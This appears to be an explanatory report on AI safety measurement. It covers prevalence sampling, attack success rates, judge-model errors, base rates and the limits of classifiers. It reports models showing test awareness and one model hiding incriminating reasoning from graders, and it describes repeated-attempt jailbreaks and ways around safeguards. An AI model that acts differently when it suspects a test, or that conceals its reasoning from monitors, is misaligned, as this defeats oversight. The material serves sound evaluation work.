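The advantage is harder to keep when the model acts as an agent, using tools and changing files over many steps. OpenAI can't test an unreleased model on live systems, where it might do damage, so a second language model imitates the tools' responses. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra this way on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, compared with 73 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's written reasoning showed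 awareness of being in a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This suggests that test awareness doesn't explain the improvement, although the exclusion would miss any awareness that a model didn't write down.

### What does a result of zero mean?

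OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At a rate of 1 in 200,000, a sample of 200,000 answers would contain one example on average, and about 37% of samples that size would contain none.

A sample with no examples still sets an upper limit on how common a behaviour can be. Suppose the behaviour occurs in a share *p* of answers. The chance that one random answer is free of it is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent answers are all free of it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, because any higher rate would have produced at least one example more than 95% of the time. When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is very close to e⁻ⁿᵖ. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, *np* must be about 3:

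***p* ≈ 3/*n***

This is why 6,000 views without a violation would support Meta's bound of 0.05%. The next table applies the rule to larger samples.

| Answers sampled, none of them violating | 95% upper bound | Violations this allows per billion answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 300,000 |
| 200,000 | 1 in 67,000 | 15,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 333,000 | 3,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 |

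A company that finds no harmful answers in a sample of 200,000 can't conclude that the rate of harmful answers is below 1 in 200,000. It would need to check about 600,000 answers and find no harmful ones.

The rule assumes that the grader recognises every example and that the answers are independent. If the grader catches only half of the examples, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. If the answers are not independent, they contain less information, so 200,000 answers from a few thousand heavy users would be less informative than 200,000 answers from different people.

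An audit needs more than one example to find a behaviour that nobody has defined yet. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice a new type of misbehaviour if it appeared at least ten times in the sample, and they allowed for up to ten new types. Under those assumptions, about 700,000 conversations were enough to rule out new types that occur in more than about 1 in 35,000 answers. The audit found no new types in GPT-5.4's real traffic, but it could have missed rarer ones.

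### Can outsiders do the same?

OpenAI can't share its users' conversations, so outside researchers need a substitute. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) of OpenAI tested whether WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, could serve as one. Its users received free access to ChatGPT models and agreed to the release of their chats. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five OpenAI models and compared the results with the company's private production data.

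Forecasts from WildChat conversations, which were two to three years old, were less accurate than those from recent private data, but better than one might expect given their age. Williams and colleagues report an average error of a factor of 2.44, against 1.75 for private data. The errors varied widely, with 95% of WildChat forecasts falling within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given behaviour 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They are useful for spotting a large difference between models, but too imprecise to confirm a company's published rate.

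Estimates based on WildChat had errors about 37 times larger for behaviours connected with agents and tools than for other behaviours. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have two user messages or fewer, and 3% consist of a single greeting, so they contain little of the long, tool-heavy work people now give models. Outsiders also can't usually see a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error on honesty-related behaviours only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

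Sheahan and Carroll then used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model as judge. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two methods agreed on the order of 53 out of 55 pairs of models. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that Petri's overall score may largely reflect common failings, such as made-up facts, that also appear in ordinary chats. The agreement therefore may not show that ordinary chats can reveal how a model behaves when the stakes are high. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave almost the same order, but it was also an OpenAI model.

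### Where the forecasts are weakest

The most serious misuse may be too rare to appear in a sample. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, and a company would need to sample about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of finding one. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, as Pinterest does with its risk scores. This would help companies detect rarer failures, but only those that some past conversation can trigger. OpenAI says that red-teaming and other adversarial tests remain necessary for this reason.

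The sample also leaves out some of the places where misuse is most likely. OpenAI excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, business accounts, software that connects directly to its models, and users who had opted out of having their data used for training. Someone planning to misuse a model has good reasons to opt out or use a temporary chat.

People also change their behaviour once a new model is available. The simulation replays messages that users wrote to the old model, and it stops after a single answer. Williams and colleagues found that simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. That is plausible for ordinary users, but attackers are the people most likely to rephrase a request after a refusal, and they are too few to have much effect on an average.

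If a new jailbreak spread after release, and people used it in 0.1% of messages and succeeded half the time, it would add 50 violations per 100,000 answers. That is more than four times GPT-5.4's rate of help with non-violent crime. Replaying older conversations could not predict this increase. In OpenAI's test, changes in what users asked caused smaller errors than the lack of realism did, but the four models were similar and were released within about seven months. Williams and colleagues say their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

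OpenAI uses the same graders to make its forecasts and to check them against real traffic, so the check does not reveal errors the graders make both times. If a grader misses half of all violations and the true rate is 40 per 100,000, a perfect simulation will forecast 20 and OpenAI will then measure 20, so the two will match at half the true rate. To find such errors, people have to label a sample independently, and even experts disagree. When clinicians judged ChatGPT's answers in mental health conversations for OpenAI, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

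For the honesty-related behaviours, the grader also reads the model's private reasoning, which may show that the model knows a claim is false. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and better able to control what it writes there. A fall in measured deception could therefore mean that a model is more honest or that its reasoning reveals less. This is less of a problem for prohibited content, which appears in the answer itself.

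## How is an attack success rate calculated, and when can two be compared?

To calculate an attack success rate, a tester needs a list of harmful goals, an attack, a target and a judge. The attack turns each goal into a prompt, and the target (a model with whatever filters surround it) answers. The judge, which may be a person or another model, then decides whether the answer achieves the goal. With *n* goals *g*₁ to *g*ₙ, an attack *A*, a target *M* and a judge *J* that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure, the rate is:

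ASR = (1/*n*) Σ *J*(*gᵢ*, *M*(*A*(*gᵢ*)))

A model's attack success rate depends on the attack, the judge and the list of goals used to measure it.

### What counts as a success?

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that most published attack success rates are the share of goals that an attacker achieves, rather than the share of attacks that succeed, as the name suggests, and that testers differ in how many attempts they allow for each goal.

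The same model can have different attack success rates, depending on what is counted and which techniques are included. Suppose a tester has 100 goals and tries technique A ten times on each. Of the 1,000 attempts, 120 succeed, so the success rate per attempt is 12%. Those successes fall on 40 different goals, so the rate within ten attempts is 40%. Technique B succeeds on 35 goals, including 20 where A failed, so the rate for an attacker who uses both is 60%.

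A search for universal jailbreaks counts techniques instead of goals. If every goal could be achieved only with its own specially written prompt, the model would have an attack success rate of 100% but no universal jailbreak.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose that each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

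**1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ**

If *p* is 1%, the chance of success is 1% for one attempt, about 10% for ten and about 87% for 200.

This formula applies to one goal at a time. Using the average success rate across all goals gives the wrong answer unless every goal is equally hard. In the table below, all three models have a success rate of 1% per attempt.

| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 200 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
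|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every goal yields 1% of the time | 1% | 9.6% | 87% | 100% |
| Half the goals yield 2% of the time, half never | 1% | 9.1% | 49% | 50% |
| A tenth of the goals yield 10% of the time, the rest never | 1% | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |

Using the average can overstate the result but never understate it. The chance of success rises quickly with *p* at first and then levels off, so concentrating the same average on fewer goals always lowers the total. A single-attempt test can't distinguish these models, although they need different fixes. Limiting an attacker to ten attempts instead of 1,000 would prevent most of the damage to the first model, but it would help the third much less, because attacks on its weak goals usually succeed within ten attempts.

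Real attempts are rarely independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than the formula predicts, and an attacker may never reach 200 attempts if the company bans their account after 20.

### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Running 1,000 attempts on every goal is expensive, so testers would like to predict the result from fewer. Measuring each goal's success rate over 100 attempts and putting it into the formula can underestimate the result. If all 100 attempts at a goal fail, its estimated *p* is zero, and the formula predicts that all 1,000 would fail too. But a goal with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of no successes in 100 attempts and less than a 1% chance of none in 1,000.

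Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, avoid this by estimating how success rates are spread across all the goals. They assume that the spread follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, *α* and *β*. When the number of attempts is large, the share of goals still unbroken shrinks in proportion to the number of attempts raised to the power −*α*. A tester who has measured the rate after *n* attempts can therefore predict it after *N*:

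ASR after *N* ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR after *n*) × (*n*/*N*)^*α*

For example, suppose attacks have succeeded on 60% of goals after 100 attempts and *α* is 0.4. Increasing the number of attempts to 1,000 would leave about 40% of the remaining goals unbroken. The unbroken share of all goals would therefore fall from 40% to 16%, and the attack success rate would rise to 84%.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 goals with three attacks, two models and two judges. They used 100 attempts to predict the attack success rate at 1,000, and their predictions were wrong by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. The largest average error for any combination of attack, model and judge was about six points.

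Which attack works better can also depend on how many attempts are allowed. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on a single attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts it had achieved 92.6% of goals, compared with 75.2% for the other. A ranking of attacks, or of models, may therefore reverse if the tester allows more attempts.

The method uses a beta distribution, which can't represent goals that attacks never achieve, so the predicted success rate always approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. For a model like the second one in the table above, a prediction for enough attempts would be badly wrong. Feng and colleagues checked predictions only up to 1,000 attempts, so their results are little evidence of the method's accuracy at a million.

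It is also hard to show that attacks on a given goal will never succeed. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) collected 12 million answers from one small model, 30,000 for each of 400 prompts. According to one judge, only two prompts never produced a jailbreak. That number rose to 23 when two judges had to agree that an answer was a jailbreak.

### The best setting and all the settings

Most attacks have settings that the tester can vary, and papers often report results for only the best one. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran two published attacks, PAIR and bijection learning, on 100 goals under many settings.

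| Attack and target | Best setting | Average setting | At least one setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 43% |

The share of goals on which the attack succeeded under at least one setting, which Maple and colleagues call union coverage, was 18 to 33 percentage points higher than the success rate of the best setting. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best setting's rate was 17%, but the attack succeeded on 43 of the 100 goals under at least one setting.

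The success rate at the best setting can also overstate how well an attack usually works. Maple and colleagues propose measuring this gap with variant sensitivity, which is the best rate minus the average rate, divided by the best rate. It is 0 if every setting works equally well and close to 1 if only one works. For PAIR on Mistral-7B it is (69 − 39.7)/69, or 0.42, and for bijection learning on the same model it is 0.80. They want papers to report both measures and the rate for every setting.

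This would be a clear improvement, since the tester already has the data. But both measures depend on which settings the tester includes. Adding ten useless settings would lower the average and raise the sensitivity measure without changing the attack. Union coverage also gives the attacker more attempts, up to 36 per goal for bijection learning. Some of the 18 to 33 points may come from the extra attempts rather than from differences between the settings. A tester could separate the two effects by running the best setting 36 times and comparing the result with union coverage.

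### Why fixed lists of attacks make models look safer

Many benchmarks run the same list of attacks on every model. Researchers chose these attacks because they worked on earlier models, and developers have since had time to train against them. A low attack success rate may therefore mean only that a developer has defended against these attacks.

Nasr and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks broke most of the 12 defences they re-tested, explain why such attacks are harder to automate against language models than against image classifiers. Search algorithms that needed little computation found misleading images more reliably than people could, but automated attacks on language models are slow, and expert humans routinely outperform them. In a contest with over 500 participants, people succeeded in every scenario, including those where the fixed attack had always failed.

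The length of the conversation can affect the success rate as much as the choice of attack. Cisco (2026) compared single-message attacks with attacks that continue over several messages. The two success rates differed by 55 percentage points for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and by 35 points in the opposite direction for Amazon's Nova Lite, so neither rate can substitute for the other.

Fixed lists have the advantage of giving every model the same test. If a tester redesigns the attack for each defence, a higher rate may mean that the defence is weaker or that the tester found a better attack. Nasr and colleagues warn that their own rates are not necessarily comparable across defences, partly because they tested each defence on the benchmark from its original paper. To compare adaptive attacks fairly, a tester can instead keep the effort the same, for example by giving the same people the same number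 of hours and attempts on each model.

### When are two rates comparable?

Chouldechova and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft Research, treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. To define that probability, a tester has to specify which answers count as harmful, what range of goals the test represents, and what the attacker knows and can do. They consider two rates comparable only if the probabilities being estimated are worth comparing ("conceptual coherence") and each test measures its own probability accurately ("measurement validity").

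Comparing two attack success rates without conceptual coherence is like judging a new drug by comparing the share of its patients who survived two years with the share of other patients who survived three. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar mismatch in work by Huang and colleagues, who reported a success rate of 89% for their own attack and 31% for an established one. The established attack got one answer per goal, while the new attack got 392, from which a scoring model picked the most promising. An attack that works 1% of the time would succeed at least once on 98% of goals if it had 392 independent attempts at each, so the comparison doesn't show that the new attack is better.

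Extra attempts may explain much of the apparent success of other attacks too. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, using settings that made its answers vary widely. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of 17 published attacks on the same model had scored 88%, also with about 50 attempts, and many of the others had scored below 60%. The comparison is rough because the judges were not identical, but if an attack scores no higher than repetition alone, there is no evidence that its method helps.

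In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) reversed the ranking of two attacks on one model by changing how many answers each could use per goal. The first attack's success rate was 32 percentage points higher than the second's when the first could use up to 25 answers and the second only one. It was 50 points lower when both could use up to five. They also changed how the first attack organised its search, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

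#### Are the goals really harmful?

The list of goals can make a test invalid even if the attempts match. The 160 requests above came from a benchmark meant to cover violations of AI companies' policies, but one asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activity against OpenAI's policy. Answering would clearly break the policy for only one, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. The benchmark's creators had reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but those rates are very weak evidence about whether the models were unsafe.

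#### How many goals are enough?

A rate based on few goals is also imprecise. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) gives a 95% interval of 41.7% to 58.3% for an attack that achieves 75 of 150 goals. Some papers use only 40 or 50 goals. With 50, an observed rate of 50% has a margin of about 14 percentage points either way. If an attack achieves none of 50 goals, the 3/*n* rule from the previous section gives an upper bound of 6%, which applies only to that attack and similar goals.

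Small technical choices can also change the success rate. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on one model under several reasonable setups, varying details such as numerical precision and prompt formatting. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. A ten-point difference between two papers may therefore come entirely from such choices.

### Errors made by judges

Reading thousands of answers takes too long, so most testers have a language model judge them. The model's errors distort an attack success rate just as labelling errors distort measured prevalence. The formula given earlier for Pinterest's labelling model applies here, with the true success rate in place of the true prevalence.

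Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can make two equally vulnerable models look different. Suppose the true attack success rate is 50% for both models, and the judge labels 80% of each model's answers correctly. If the judge's recall is 90% and its false-positive rate is 30% on the first model's answers, but 76% and 16% on the second's, the measured rates will be 60% and 46%. This can happen when one model's writing style leads the judge to mislabel its answers. Claude 2.1, for example, had an unusual way of answering safely that judges often mislabeled as compliance. Testers should therefore measure a judge's errors separately for each model and each attack.

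The simplest judges look for stock phrases of refusal and count any answer without one as a success. Nguyen and colleagues found that one attack succeeded 96.0% of the time according to such a judge, but only 2.7% according to a language model that also assessed whether the answer was specific and convincing. When they reviewed 50 of the answers, 31 merely restated the request. For another attack, the language model was more lenient than a classifier trained on human preferences, giving a success rate of 37.3% where the classifier gave zero.

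Language models given identical instructions can disagree almost as much. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight models sort the same 900 answers into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. The share each model marked as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. Small models did worst, mostly because they labelled harmful answers as evasions when the answers were presented as a story or came with a disclaimer.

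On a second set of 900 answers, one small judge found no compliance, while Bin Safi's reference judge found 128 cases. Yet the two agreed on 78% of the answers, because most were obvious refusals. Agreement is misleading here for the same reason accuracy is misleading for a classifier of rare violations. Bin Safi recommends that testers publish how many answers the judge put in each category, which would have exposed this failure. The reference judge may also have been too lenient. In a sample from the first set, human reviewers found compliance in an estimated 27.1% of answers, compared with 16.5% for the reference judge.

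Better judges exist. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on answers that people had already labelled. The best, JADES, breaks each harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. On 330 answers that were not refusals, it was right 95.2% of the time and had a false-positive rate of 3.9%. The judge from JailbreakBench was right 85.5% of the time, but its precision was only 64.7%. Those figures imply that it marked 85 answers as successes, of which 30 were wrong, and missed 18 of the 73 real successes. Its attack success rate would be 26%, compared with 22% from the human labels. The two rates are close only because the 18 missed successes offset 18 of the 30 false positives.

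Repeated attempts make a judge's false positives much more damaging. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its answers at random. After 200 attempts per goal, the judge would report at least one success on about 87% of the goals. When Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B 50 unmodified requests 100 times each, the success rate was 100% according to a phrase-matching judge and 50% according to a language-model judge. Testers who allow many attempts need to check the reported successes by hand.

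Judges also respond to wording that has nothing to do with harm. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 models as safety judges and found that apologetic language alone could shift their preferences by up to 98%. Some judges decline to grade an answer, and a tester who counts those cases as failed attacks will understate the attack success rate. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* reports these cases separately.

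### MLCommons' Resilience Gap

One way to make a fair comparison is to test the same model with and without attacks, keeping the goals and the judge the same. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes a draft benchmark that does this, developed by the industry consortium MLCommons. Each model first answers 1,200 hazardous prompts as written, then answers versions that the testers have altered with publicly known jailbreaks. The benchmark's Resilience Gap is the share of acceptable answers without attacks minus the share with them.

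Across 39 models with publicly available weights, the average share of acceptable answers fell from 79.9% to 60.1% under attack, so the share of violating answers roughly doubled. Every model scored worse, and 35 of the 39 dropped by at least one grade on the benchmark's five-grade scale. MLCommons did not name the models, so a buyer can't use these results to choose between them.

The gap between a model's scores with and without attacks can show how much its safety depends on people asking plainly. It should be read alongside both scores, because if a model is already unsafe without attacks, its score has less room to fall. Sexual content had the smallest gap of the 12 hazard categories, at 6.4 points, but also the lowest share of acceptable answers under attack, at 52.9%. The score without attacks does not measure prevalence, because every prompt in the test is hazardous and most real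 conversations are not.

The judge's errors make the size of the gap uncertain. On a labelled set of 921 items that the testers altered with the attacks, it passed 17.1% of violating answers and wrongly flagged 29.7% of acceptable ones. At those error rates, a perfectly safe model would score 70.3%, yet the average score without attacks was 79.9%. The judge therefore seems to wrongly flag acceptable answers more often when the prompt contains an attack. If so, a safe model that the attacks did not affect could still appear to lose about ten points, half of the reported gap. Goel and colleagues say that the judge's accuracy would not be acceptable in a finished benchmark.

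The benchmark also averages over its attacks with equal weight. Goel and colleagues found that a few attacks caused most of the damage and that weaker ones reduced the average gap. A real attacker would use whichever attack worked best, so adding ten weak attacks would shrink the gap without making anyone safer. The attacks are also fixed and already public, so the gap understates what an adaptive attacker could do.

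Goel and colleagues intend the benchmark to help developers find and fix weaknesses to known kinds of jailbreak. They state that it does not assess risk, since an attacker needs to succeed only once. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* promised a full version for the first quarter of 2026, with a more accurate judge, more kinds of attack and public leaderboards. In June 2026, MLCommons still described the benchmark as a draft.

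## Why can a safeguard pass one test and fail the other?

A safeguard can stop nearly all the harm in ordinary use and still fail against a few people who study it. The example below uses invented numbers, but the arithmetic applies to any large service.

### A service with 100 million conversations a day

Suppose a chatbot service has 100 million conversations a day, and in 1,000 of them the user seeks help causing serious harm. A classifier checks every conversation and blocks those it flags. Its recall is 99% and its false-positive rate is 0.1%.

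| | Classifier flags it | Classifier passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks serious harm | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Acceptable | 99,999 | 99,899,001 | 99,999,000 |
| Total | 100,989 | 99,899,011 | 100,000,000 |

Only 10 harmful conversations get through, or 1 in 10 million. Of the 100,989 conversations the classifier blocks, 990 are harmful, a precision of about 1%.

Precision is this low because harmful requests are so rare. If *θ* is the share of conversations that seek harm, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-positive rate:

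precision = *rθ* / (*rθ* + *f*(1 − *θ*))

Here *θ* is 0.001%, so the false-positive rate *f* affects precision far more than recall *r* does. Perfect recall would raise precision only from 0.98% to 0.99%. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about 0.001%.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about software that monitors a computer network for break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small network that logs a million records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, its false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected staff to stop responding.

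AI monitors have the same difficulty even when the events are much more common. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tested whether language models can predict, from the first part of an AI agent's actions, that the agent is about to do something unethical. It assumed 8% of cases were unethical, 8,000 times the share in the example above. No model met its lenient standard of missing at most 25% of unethical cases with a precision of at least 70%.

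### Fifty more successes a day

Now suppose five attackers each try 200 variations of a harmful request. If each variation has an independent 1% chance of getting past the classifier, the repeated-attempt formula gives each attacker an 87% chance of at least one success. The attackers share what works and together use it 50 times a day.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations that get through each day | 10 | 60 |
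| Share of all conversations | 1 in 10 million | 6 in 10 million |
| Expected number in a random sample of 200,000 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Precision | 0.98% | 0.98% |
| Recall | 99% | 94% |
| Success rate for someone using the shared technique | not applicable | near 100% |

Serious harm has become six times as common, but a random sample of 200,000 conversations still has an 89% chance of containing none of it. Measured prevalence would therefore probably be zero before and after the increase. The company would have to label 10 million conversations to expect even six examples.

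Finding no successful harmful requests in a sample of 200,000 conversations wouldn't even show that the classifier was switched on. By the 3/*n* rule, that result rules out only rates above about 1 in 67,000, which is 1,500 conversations a day on this service. If the classifier were off, all 1,000 harmful requests could succeed, and about one sample in seven would still contain none of them.

Enforcement metrics might briefly improve while the attackers were searching, because the classifier would block about 990 of their 1,000 attempts. If they made all the attempts in one day, precision that day would nearly double, to 1.9%.

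### Attackers choose their inputs

The classifier catches 99% of harmful requests in their usual phrasing. An attacker looks for the phrasings it misses, so its 1% miss rate is a poor guide to how hard those phrasings are to find.

A tiny error rate on random inputs does not guarantee safety against an attacker who searches for errors. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes an extreme case from earlier work, in which a model tested on an artificial dataset made errors on fewer than 1 in 100 million random inputs, yet an attacker could reliably find them. The mathematical link between error rate and vulnerability was specific to the artificial data, and Gilmer and colleagues note that nobody had shown it for real images.

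Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, adds that security depends on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models. He points out that a simple attack on image classifiers could cause an error nearly every time, using inputs from a set so small that random sampling would never find one.

### One success can serve many people

Once an attacker has a technique that works, other people can use it without repeating the search.

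Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives several examples of such reuse, though most involve ways around access controls rather than jailbreaks. One criminal found an attack that worked and repeated it, with small changes, against about thirty AI companies in about four days. A reseller gave more than a dozen unrelated customers access to Claude from a region where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Another operator, which served dozens of life-science researchers, built a feature that sent requests to a rival's more permissive model when Claude would refuse them, so the researchers needed no skill at evading safeguards.

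### A few events can cause most of the harm

Suppose the 10 ordinary misses each help with a $1,000 fraud, while one of the attackers' 50 successes leads to a break-in that costs a company $10 million. The attacks raise prevalence sixfold, because it counts every violating conversation equally, but they raise the day's losses about a thousandfold.

Anthropic describes a real case that was this uneven, in which one criminal group broke into a single software provider and used that access to take data from about 200 of the provider's customers.

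Counting what an attacker asks for may not identify the worst cases either. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) scored 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. An espionage group that had broken into government targets in several countries received the maximum risk score of 100. It had used 30 known attack techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts had each used about as many, and some low-risk accounts had used more. The group stood out because it had built software that let Claude carry out many stages of an attack by itself.

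### The measuring tools have the same blind spots

The example so far assumes that the sample's labels are all correct. If the company uses its own classifier as the labeller, it will find none of the 60 harmful conversations, even if it checks all 100 million. A similar classifier might catch some of the 10 ordinary misses but do badly on the other 50, because the attackers kept only attempts that got past one like it.

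The share of unflagged conversations that are harmless doesn't show how well a classifier detects attacks. In the original example that share is 99.99999%, and it would still be 99.999% if the classifier flagged nothing. When attacks are rare, the absence of an alarm nearly always means that nothing is wrong, no matter how poor the detector is. Axelsson called this the base-rate fallacy in reverse.

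Estimates of recall are also likely to be too high, because a company can calculate recall only on harmful conversations it has recognised. Anthropic says that openly malicious requests often come from less sophisticated users, while more capable users make their work look legitimate. Several groups developing weapons also spread their work over many sessions so that no single session revealed its purpose. A reviewer who saw one of those sessions in a random sample could reasonably label it acceptable, and a better classifier might too if it also judged conversations one at a time.

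Some conversations may be missing altogether. The operator that served life-science researchers had an arrangement in which the provider keeps no record of what users write. Guru and colleagues' study of 832 accounts has a related limitation, because it includes only accounts that Anthropic detected.

A separate labeller can reduce these problems. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a benchmark study from the AI safety organisation CeSIA, found that language models often answer questions that they label harmful when asked to classify them. A model used as a labeller can catch some of its own failures, though an attacker may find harmful inputs that the model both answers and fails to label as harmful.

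### When is an average the right measure?

Suppose the same service gives needlessly alarming medical answers in 0.1% of conversations, or 100,000 a day. Users aren't trying to get these answers, so they won't look for a way around a fix. Each answer does modest harm, and the total harm grows with the number of people who receive one. A random sample of 200,000 conversations would contain about 200 such answers, with a standard error of about 14, so the company could easily detect a fall of one third, which would spare about 33,000 people a day.

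An attack success rate would be much less useful for this problem. A determined tester could probably get an alarming answer from any model, but that wouldn't show how many patients receive one without trying. Prevalence is also the right measure for many kinds of insult, bad advice and unwanted sexual content, if they are common enough to appear in the sample and a few extreme cases don't cause most of the harm.

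Many services face both kinds of harm and have to trade one against the other. Goodfellow argues that it is usually too optimistic to assume that an attacker is never present and too pessimistic to assume that one always is. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a defence that made an image classifier more robust to attack but less accurate on ordinary images. The defended classifier was better than the undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

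That calculation counts all errors equally, which would rule out almost any defence that inconvenienced ordinary users, because only 0.001% of conversations on the invented service seek serious harm. A stricter classifier that stopped the attackers' 50 successes but blocked 50,000 more legitimate conversations would be worthwhile only if one success did at least 1,000 times as much harm as one wrongful block. That is easy to believe if the attacker gets help with a biological weapon, but not if they get help writing an insult.

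### Safeguards that stop experts but fail ordinary users

A classifier that blocked every conversation would have an attack success rate of zero, but it would also refuse every legitimate request. Real safeguards can also refuse too much, though to a lesser degree. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to resist universal jailbreaks. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations, the system increased the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would refuse 380,000 more each day.

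Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) say in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that this refusal rate and the computing power the system needed limited its practical use. Their improved version flagged 0.05% of real traffic, and in 1,700 hours of red-teaming nobody found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. A company can thus improve both measures at once. But 0.05% would still be 50,000 conversations a day on the invented service. Even if these included all 1,000 harmful ones, precision would be only 2%.

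A strong result also applies only to the harms that the safeguard covers. Cunningham and colleagues' system covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it isn't meant to stop fraud, harassment or bad advice about suicide, which are far more common. A company that reported only its resistance to weapons jailbreaks would leave out most of the harm that its users encounter.

Some safeguards detect signs of an attack instead of the harm itself. The CeSIA study tested several commercial and open-source detectors in early 2025. Some flagged any question written in the style of a known jailbreak, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe. Two of them, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, caught none of the plainly worded harmful questions in some of the most dangerous categories. Such a detector could score very well on a test made up only of known jailbreaks but would still miss plainly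 worded harmful questions. The study covered only a few products and could not test the private systems that large AI companies use.

Safeguards can also overlap. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) found that monitors flagged many users whose harmful requests the model was about to decline. These flags count as correct, but they prevent no harmful answers. If the model on the invented service would have refused 900 of the 1,000 harmful requests, the classifier could prevent at most 100 harmful answers a day, even with perfect recall. Flags on declined requests can still help a company find accounts to ban.

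### Are the attackers in these tests realistic?

Critics of worst-case testing argue that it prepares companies for attackers who don't exist. Gilmer and colleagues reviewed the research on protecting image classifiers from tiny changes to a picture and found no convincing real case in which an attacker would need the change to be invisible. A popular example was a stop sign altered so subtly that only a self-driving car would misread it, but they point out that anyone who wanted to cause a crash could knock the sign over, which is easier and always works.

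A defence built for the wrong attacker can also make a system less safe. Many of the defences they reviewed increased errors on ordinary images, so an attacker who submitted unaltered pictures until one was misclassified would succeed more easily than before. They also tested a leading defence for a classifier of handwritten digits. When they changed the background in ways any person would notice, the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%.

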